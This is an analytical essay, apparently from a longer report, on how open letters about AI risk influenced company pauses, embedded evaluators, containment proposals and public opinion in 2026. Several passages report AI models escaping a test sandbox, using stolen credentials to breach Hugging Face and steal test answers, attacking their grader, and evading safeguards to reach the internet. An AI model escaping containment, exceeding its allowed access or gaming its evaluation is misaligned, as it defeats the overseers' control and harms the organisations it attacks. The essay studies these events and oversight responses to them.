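| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | More time for safety, and human control |

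The letter was not among these reasons, though it could still have affected a decision that people later explained in other terms. But concern was already growing before the letter appeared. A photograph published with Huo (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, shows protesters marching in San Francisco on 11 July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". Anthropic's research on automation had appeared in June, as had Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay in which he called for mandatory testing and government powers to restrict dangerous models.

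The Hugging Face breach was the most alarming event of the period. OpenAI admitted in the week before the letter that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had only just released, and a more powerful research system had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Nolan, the models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the cybersecurity test they were being given. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

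The signatories did not mention the breach, and their argument about automated research predated it. The breach probably helped the letter attract signatures and coverage by giving people a concrete example of systems acting outside their developers' control. It also makes the letter's effects harder to isolate, because the two events came within about a week of each other and either could have made people more cautious that summer.

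### OpenAI's pauses

The security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses much better than the letter does. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A company that has just broken into another firm's systems has legal and commercial reasons to take these steps even without a letter from its employees.

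In September another internal model got around OpenAI's safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. This pause also followed a specific failure, and OpenAI said it weakened its competitive position.

The letter may still have made these decisions easier. Pachocki and Chen, who led OpenAI's research, had already told the public that the world might need to slow down, so they could hardly object when their own company did. Pachocki later took a stronger position, writing on 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But OpenAI has not publicly given the letter as a reason for either pause, and the company would probably have paused without it.

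### Amodei's September essay

Six weeks after the letter asked for the option to slow down, Amodei (2026) called for actually slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to get into the system that was grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though he acknowledged that the actual breach had hurt nobody and cost little.

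Amodei also explained why he had not favoured a pause in 2023. He said the models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous systems, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. This argument supports slowing down later rather than earlier. But the 2023 signatories had wanted to spend the time writing safety rules and setting up regulators, which people could have done with weaker models, so it doesn't fully answer their case.

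Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-level access who check whether it follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei compared this step to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

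The phrase "pacing the frontier" in the essay links to the letter's website. This is the most direct evidence of the letter's influence, but it shows only that the two share vocabulary and aims. Amodei did not list the letter among the things that had convinced him, and as a signatory he already agreed with it. At most, he learned from the letter how many people at competing companies would support the proposal.

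Coxon resigned four days before Amodei published the essay. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published, since his staff were questioning the company in public, but it does not explain his proposals, which follow from his June essay and the events of the summer.

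### The embedded evaluators

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. In a longer statement in mid-September, Altman distinguished pacing from stopping and accepted that pacing would slow OpenAI somewhat. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him saying that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting.

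Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back production, and a joint slowdown might count as one. Amodei therefore thought that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman thought companies could begin without it, and that they most clearly needed the government for international coordination. The letter's signatories had asked for help with international coordination.

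Anthropic carried out its promise within five weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks or incidents, but it could require narrow redactions. METR could dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

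These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first sought. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so one who is too critical could lose the next contract or invitation. Bank supervisors do not have this problem, because banks cannot choose them.

Anthropic presented the evaluators' access as the fulfilment of Amodei's pledge, so the pledge fairly clearly caused this change in conduct. The evidence that the letter led to the pledge is weaker. Evaluators inside each company could help verify a slowdown, which fits the letter's aim and Schulman's hope that companies would start on their own, but the signatories did not propose them.

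Another METR report showed that the calls for pacing had so far had little effect on the speed of AI development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* described the findings on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the research. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could report the result. The report supports the signatories' claim that automation was already speeding up AI research. It does not prove that Amodei was insincere, because a comparison with the previous year would not show a slowdown that had only just begun.

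### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic then delayed some of its own work. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Business Standard reported that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model.

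Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. It can study the model's safety immediately. This rule addresses the danger described in the letter more directly than any other measure of 2026, but two weeks is short, and only Anthropic has adopted the rule.

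Amodei said that Anthropic was being proactive, and that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If so, the delay differs from OpenAI's two pauses, which both followed specific failures. The summer's breaches still influenced Amodei's general view of the danger, as he had written in September.

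Politics may be part of the explanation. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month, and a company that wants to shape new laws is more credible if it already follows some of its own proposals. Amodei said the voluntary steps demonstrated Anthropic's belief in its principles. Competition also mattered less than usual. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February so that it would consider a delay when it had a significant lead, and by the autumn some observers thought it was ahead. A six-week delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a company trying to catch up.

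The letter is at best a distant cause of the delay. Its signatories had asked for government action, and at the start of his November essay Amodei traced his proposals to his September essay rather than to the letter. Both essays probably grew out of a concern about automated research that Anthropic had held since at least June.

OpenAI published an essay by Altman and Brockman later the same day. They argued that people must remain in control of the future and that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. They wrote that even a system that perfectly shared human goals might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. They also wanted developers to have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, under shared standards that would stop careful companies from falling behind. The Free Press Journal's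 *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

OpenAI announced no new pause that day. Altman had been making the same argument about control since September, and in early November he wrote that control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The essay came hours after Anthropic's, so OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid looking less careful than its main competitor. The demand for shared standards resembles the letter's reasoning, but any company that had paused alone and fallen behind would want the same thing.

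### The critics' case

The most common criticism was that the companies would profit from the restraint they recommended. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Warnings about a technology's power can also impress investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

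Commercial interest explains the July letter less well than it explains Amodei's essay. More than 500 signatories worked at OpenAI or Google and had no reason to protect Anthropic's lead. Some restraint also hurt the companies' business. OpenAI weakened its competitive position by pausing work, and Altman delayed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". However, the harm came from these later decisions, not from the signing of the letter.

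Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. He objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. That objection applies more strongly to the embedded evaluators, whom the companies choose, than to the letter, whose signatories had asked a government to act.

Critics also suspected, as they had in 2023, that new rules would protect established companies. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto). It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also proposed keeping advanced chips from China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

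The companies' lobbying complicates this criticism. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat rules on outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI would have had less reason to resist those rules if it had expected regulation to protect it, though it may have wanted only rules it could help write. Amodei argued in November that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further, which would make it harder for the industry to weaken regulation everywhere by influencing federal law alone. Rules that apply only to frontier models would also spare most start-ups.

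A more basic weakness was that the signatories set no thresholds. They did not specify how fast is too fast, who would decide, or how anyone would know when the tools were ready. Nolan called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". The usual defence is that people have to agree to build a mechanism before they can settle when to use it, and that fewer people would have signed a letter with a number in it. That is reasonable for a first step, but the lack of thresholds also let OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the letter without committing to slow down under any particular conditions.

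By November OpenAI had suggested that thresholds could rest mainly on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower number means better prediction. Regulators could compare companies this way only if all of them used the same test text and method. Perplexity also does not measure how dangerous a model is, and OpenAI proposed using it alongside other tests. Business Standard noted that there was still no agreed measure of when a system becomes too capable, or of when a company can safely use one to help train its successor.

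### The government's answer

The Trump administration treated slowing down as a danger. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a serious objection to the United States pausing alone, but the signatories had asked for tools that would let the United States and China slow down together. Trump also rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay, and on 29 September he promised not to "stifle" AI.

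Later that day Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no government auditor and no common method of testing.

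The security incidents clearly influenced the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The quoted passages, which cover all four layers, mention neither the letter nor pacing. The administration also had a political reason to prefer an accord, which let it respond to public alarm without supporting a law. However, the signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into laws or regulations might later make sense.

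The accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had settled. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei called the accord only "a start". He later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity, since a company can hire an outside auditor without giving anyone employee-level access.

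By early December 2026, the US government had not done what the letter asked. The accord covers only American companies, and none of its four layers provides a way to control the speed of development across them. The talks with China come closer, because they are international and a treaty on pacing would have to begin with talks. The planned hotline, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay, is for reporting incidents. It might build some of the trust that a joint slowdown needs, but it would not let either country check what the other was training.

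## The scientists' letters on outside oversight, September and October 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, but he left open who would pay them and whom they would report to. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and professional evaluators proposed terms in an open letter. In another letter, published on 13 October, about 400 scientists asked for shared rules on containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks.

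### The conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised the September letter. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell; Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency; and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Many others ran or worked for evaluation organisations, so they were proposing terms for their own work.

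The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked every frontier AI company to let outside evaluators examine its models, its safety practices and any serious incidents. Its signatories set five conditions, which the table compares with the terms that Anthropic agreed with METR in October.

| What the signatories asked for | What Anthropic agreed with METR |
|---|---|
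| No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it or makes payment depend on its findings | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks or incidents |
| Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise | METR was the first organisation to start |
| Evaluators publish their methods and findings, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only a few critical interests | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
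| Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators can count on funding even after unflattering findings | Anthropic chooses its evaluators, so a critical one could lose the next invitation |
| Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who assess comparable risks, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties | METR has roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |

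Anthropic's terms come closest to the signatories' conditions on access and publication, but do not fully match either. The signatories asked only for the same access as internal risk assessors have, so withholding the model's architecture breaks the access condition only if Anthropic's own assessors can see it.

OpenAI moved more slowly and was still finalising contracts with evaluators in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot settle this, but the dispute exposed a gap in the letter. The signatories wanted protection for evaluators and "candid and direct" conversations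 with staff, but they did not ask companies to protect the staff who take part in them.

In November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. This fulfilled OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, but does not show that it accepted the signatories' conditions.

### Shaping a promise that already existed

The letter cannot have caused the companies' pledges, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both made them before it appeared, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) pointed out the same day in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. The signatories began by welcoming the idea and linking to posts by Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, said part of the aim was to get companies to honour their recent promises, according to *百余名专家联名呼吁：AI巨头应强化独立安全评估机制*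 (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. He conceded that the companies could ignore the letter, but thought this might damage their credibility.

A letter can still change the terms of a promise, and this one came at a good time, while the companies were deciding what to offer. There is some evidence of a change, since the terms Anthropic announced in October gave the company less control over publication than it had first sought.

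But METR had to agree to those terms, and it did not need the letter to know what to ask for. In May it had applied AEF-1, the forum's own standard for minimum evaluation conditions. The evaluator SecureBio had also built its principles on that standard. Employee-level access did not come from the letter either, since it was part of Amodei's original offer. Even before that offer, in January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) had called for independent auditors with deep access to companies' non-public information.

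METR's own bargaining is therefore the best explanation for the better terms. Stosz pointed out that very few organisations have the technical credibility and capacity to do this work, so losing one hurts a company. The letter may have strengthened METR's position by making it harder for Anthropic to find a respected evaluator who would accept weaker terms.

Evaluators compete for this work, which can push them to accept weaker terms. Suppose two of them want to assess the same company, and one insists on publishing its findings while the other would keep them secret. The company can choose the second, and the first will be tempted to give way next time. If both publicly endorse the same minimum terms, neither can easily undercut the other. The signatories went only part of the way towards this, because they signed in a personal capacity and did not promise to refuse contracts that fell short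 of their conditions, a promise that would have given them real leverage.

### Doubts about the evaluators' independence

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's twelve member organisations are independent enough to meet the letter's first condition. He says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for evaluation groups, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. He asks how people would feel about oil company evaluators with similar ties to the oil industry.

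Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and for a charitable funder before he co-founded Guidelight, one of the groups in question. Hedley is a poor example of deference to industry, since he also helped lead the 2025 campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. METR, too, reported that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was calling for slower progress. These cases show that ties to the industry do not always produce soft evaluations. But he also worries about whether the public will trust the evaluators, and a record of tough findings may not reassure people who see who funds them.

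Bak-Coleman makes a more precise complaint about the AEF-1 standard, which the signatories had offered as an example of good terms. Under its checklist, evaluators state whether their staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors, which misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No." He cites METR's own disclosures for this, but the signatories wanted evaluators to mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them.

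Another problem is that a competitor may partly own Goodfire, the company OpenAI chose to assess it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may still hold its shares. As Bak-Coleman explains, the standard requires an evaluator to disclose such a stake but does not forbid it. The letter's condition that no frontier company should own an evaluator could rule out any shareholding or only a controlling one. The announcements do not reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

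Even fully independent evaluators would still have to rely on unreliable tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that accuracy falls as evaluators move from a single model to many systems acting together. The Hugging Face breach involved many agents acting together. An embedded evaluator might learn about such an incident before the public does, but would not necessarily predict it.

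### The October letter on containment

The October signatories, from 34 countries, wanted governments to create an international body that would set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), companies would have to report every containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

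The signatories also asked for the most capable models to start out isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight. They argued that anyone who develops or tests such models should adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work on formal rules, rather than wait for the new body. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols that the group drafted it after talking to people in AI and computer security.

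The registry would help companies learn from each other's failures, which embedded evaluators can only partly do. An evaluator inside Anthropic learns from Anthropic's failures, but OpenAI's engineers may never hear about them and may repeat them. Companies also decide how much to reveal. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who once led an evaluation team at Anthropic and signed the September letter, told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had not disclosed all the incidents in which it lost control of its models. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims, but a duty to report incidents to the registry would make checking easier. Delaying publication makes sense, because an immediate report could show attackers a weakness that other companies had not yet fixed.

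Isolation is the more burdensome demand for companies. A model without a network connection cannot serve customers or do research that requires the internet, so a company that isolates its model for longer than its rivals loses time. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and it explains why the signatories thought voluntary commitments were not enough. A common standard would delay every company equally if governments enforced it. Someone would also have to decide when a model could leave isolation, and companies would have strong reasons to press for an early date.

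### Engineering failures and existing law

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents primarily reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Some security specialists took a similar view. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, head of the company Above Security, blamed "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion".

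The signatories partly agreed with LeCun. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and thought better isolation could have prevented them. His diagnosis is therefore weak grounds for rejecting their demands, since governments set standards for bridges and aircraft because engineers make mistakes. It is a better argument against reading the incidents as evidence that AI might cause human extinction. But poor security explains only how the models got out, not why they then attacked other organisations, which is a question about their training.

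The European Commission's best-known position also predates the letter. Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of its technology policy, told Reuters on 9 October, four days before the letter came out, that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of rogue AI systems.

She had a point, because the act already covers serious risks and incident reports. However, an EU law cannot create an international standard, and other companies learn nothing from a confidential report to the AI Office. The act's duties also apply mainly to models on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover an experimental model that a company is still testing in another country. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research system.

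Other governments had also begun to act before the scientists wrote. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and include a way to report incidents. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. This made independent testing easier, but it happened two days before the letter, so the letter was not the reason. If governments eventually set up a body like the one the scientists wanted, it will be hard to separate the scientists' influence from that of Solomon's proposal and of the breaches that prompted both the proposal and the letter.

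The seven weeks between the letter and early December were also too short for governments to negotiate an international body. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA asked one sympathetic national agency for an advisory committee, and even that took three months. A fairer early measure is whether companies changed how they contain models during tests, but outsiders can seldom see this, and OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its security in the summer, before the letter.

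### The companies' letter on cyber defence

AI companies had published their own open letter about cyberattacks on 27 August. More than 100 companies and other organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. DW also lists IBM, Cisco, SAP and Deutsche Telekom as signatories.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI would make attacks far more common "in the coming months". It asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and demand better security in what it buys. It asked security firms to share what they know about threats, and governments to coordinate the response and pay for the defence of essential services. It also asked frontier AI companies to give defenders access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical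 help.

The signatories did not mention the Hugging Face breach or ask anyone to isolate models during tests. Yet OpenAI had admitted in a report the day before the letter that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Someone who read only the letter would think the danger came from other people's use of AI, when some of that summer's most publicised attacks had come from the signatories' own models.

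Letters about AI risk are usually addressed to companies, and writing their own let the companies choose which part of the problem to describe. They asked hospitals, water companies and governments to do much of the work. They also recommended wider use of AI for defence, which several of them sell. Their requests to frontier AI companies were partly requests to themselves, so they could have announced how much money they would give and by when. Without an amount or a date, "significant funding" is too vague to hold them to.

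The companies' advice can be right even though it serves their interests. A hospital with outdated software is vulnerable whichever model an attacker uses, and containing OpenAI's models would not stop a criminal from using someone else's. The companies also had means that the scientists lacked. Visa can refuse to buy insecure software, and OpenAI can give a water company free access to a model, without persuading a government first. Competition was no obstacle, because better-protected hospitals do not help one AI company overtake another. The October signatories asked for measures that would delay the developers and expose their mistakes, and the companies had left those measures out of their own letter.

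## What surveys, experiments and studies of other campaigns show

Researchers can't observe what OpenAI or the European Parliament would have done without the 2023 pause letter, but they can show a warning to some people and not to others, or compare more than a hundred campaigns against companies. Most of this research is about news headlines, political endorsements, consumer boycotts and other things that resemble open letters on AI, so its findings apply to the letters only to the extent that they are similar.

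### Warnings and public opinion

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement feared that talk of future catastrophe would distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments, having filed their hypotheses and methods in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

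The catastrophic headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

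These experiments are good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop people worrying about bias or lost jobs. But as the research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't show how parliaments divide their time or how foundations divide their money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the distraction claim "largely unsupported" for institutions too, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown. However, ChatGPT raised interest in every aspect of AI, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the warnings about extinction. Governments also differed, with Sunak giving far more weight to catastrophe in 2023 than Biden did.

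In April 2023, an earlier and weaker study, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven real news articles and videos on 50 Americans each. Depending on the item, between about 30% and 52% of the group showed greater awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction. One item was a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, presumably his essay explaining why he had not signed the pause letter. Readers' average estimate of the risk rose by 11 percentage points after they read it. However, the study compared answers before and after without a control group, and participants could easily guess what the organisers hoped to find.

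Open letters also tell readers that experts agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested this kind of message in two preregistered experiments. Reading that scientists agreed led people to believe that they did, which made them more hopeful and more supportive of AI research. The study supports the idea that perceived agreement among scientists can change attitudes, but its messages favoured AI, so it does not show that warnings work equally well.

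A list of signatories is also weaker evidence of consensus than a survey of a whole field. Thirty thousand names show that many people agree, but not what proportion of experts do. And many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed disagreed with parts of the text they had signed.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard University, used the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. It also compares earlier polls that used the same wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. These figures measure agreement with the statement, not whether Geoffrey Hinton's or Sam Altman's signature changed anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would have to show the signatories' names to only some of the respondents.

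People who worry about AI do not necessarily support a particular demand. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, based on a master's dissertation at Oxford, tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Frightening messages raised their sense of danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages did more to raise support for regulation in general, because they also convinced people that regulation could work. The pause letter was therefore right to describe the safety work that a pause would allow, while the extinction statement warned of a danger without proposing a remedy.

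*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children motivated them most, and messages about extinction least. The team came from organisations that want more public engagement with AI, but the result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms.

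Companies can also influence opinion. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation. Outside an experiment, people who read an open letter usually also read the companies' reply, so a test of the letter alone probably overstates its effect.

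### Whether scientists lose trust by taking sides

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment from the summer of 2021 that tested what happened when people learned of this. Half of the 4,260 American participants read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

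| Effect of reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | No clear change |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | No clear change |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | No clear change |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 20th percentile. Behaviour changed as well. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement did not noticeably change either side's opinion of the candidates.

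Like a journal's endorsement of a political candidate, an open letter uses scientific standing to support a judgement that science alone cannot settle. But most AI letters call for a policy, not a vote for a candidate. Zhang draws the same distinction in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, a summary for general readers, and cites an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. The signatories of an AI letter also speak for themselves, whereas readers may expect a journal to be neutral.

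AI was also a less partisan subject than the 2020 election. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to protect the public interest. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence that month, which made it hard to see the scientists who signed it as taking a party's side.

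That protection may have weakened in 2026, when Trump rejected a slowdown and politicians on the left sponsored the main bill for a pause. A scientist who endorses such a bill is in a situation more like *Nature*'s than one who signed a letter in 2023. Trump supporters who had not expected the journal to take sides lost the most trust in it, so well-known campaigners such as Hinton may lose less trust than colleagues who sign for the first time. Zhang measured the effects only once, shortly after people read the message, so he could not tell how long the loss of trust lasted.

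### When companies give way to activists

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) separates two ways a boycott can hurt a company. It can interfere with the company's access to money, which King measured through its share price, or damage its image through the press.

King studied 133 US boycotts, which targeted 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that about a quarter won some concession. Share prices fell an average of 0.5% after the announcement and about 0.7% for each further day of national coverage. Sales usually suffered little, because people who support a boycott often keep buying the product.

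Press coverage predicts a campaign's success better than the number of supporters does. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that boycotts with more coverage won more concessions, especially from companies whose reputation had recently declined. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he calls coverage the best predictor of success, ahead of "how many people sign onto a petition". BYU's *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that he and Sarah Soule studied 28 years of protests and found that larger protests did not cause larger falls in share prices.

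OpenAI's retreat on non-disparagement agreements in 2024 fits these results well. The company gave way within days of Vox's reports, when its reputation was already suffering. The pause letter is harder to reconcile with them, because it received more coverage than most boycotts but won no concession on its main demand.

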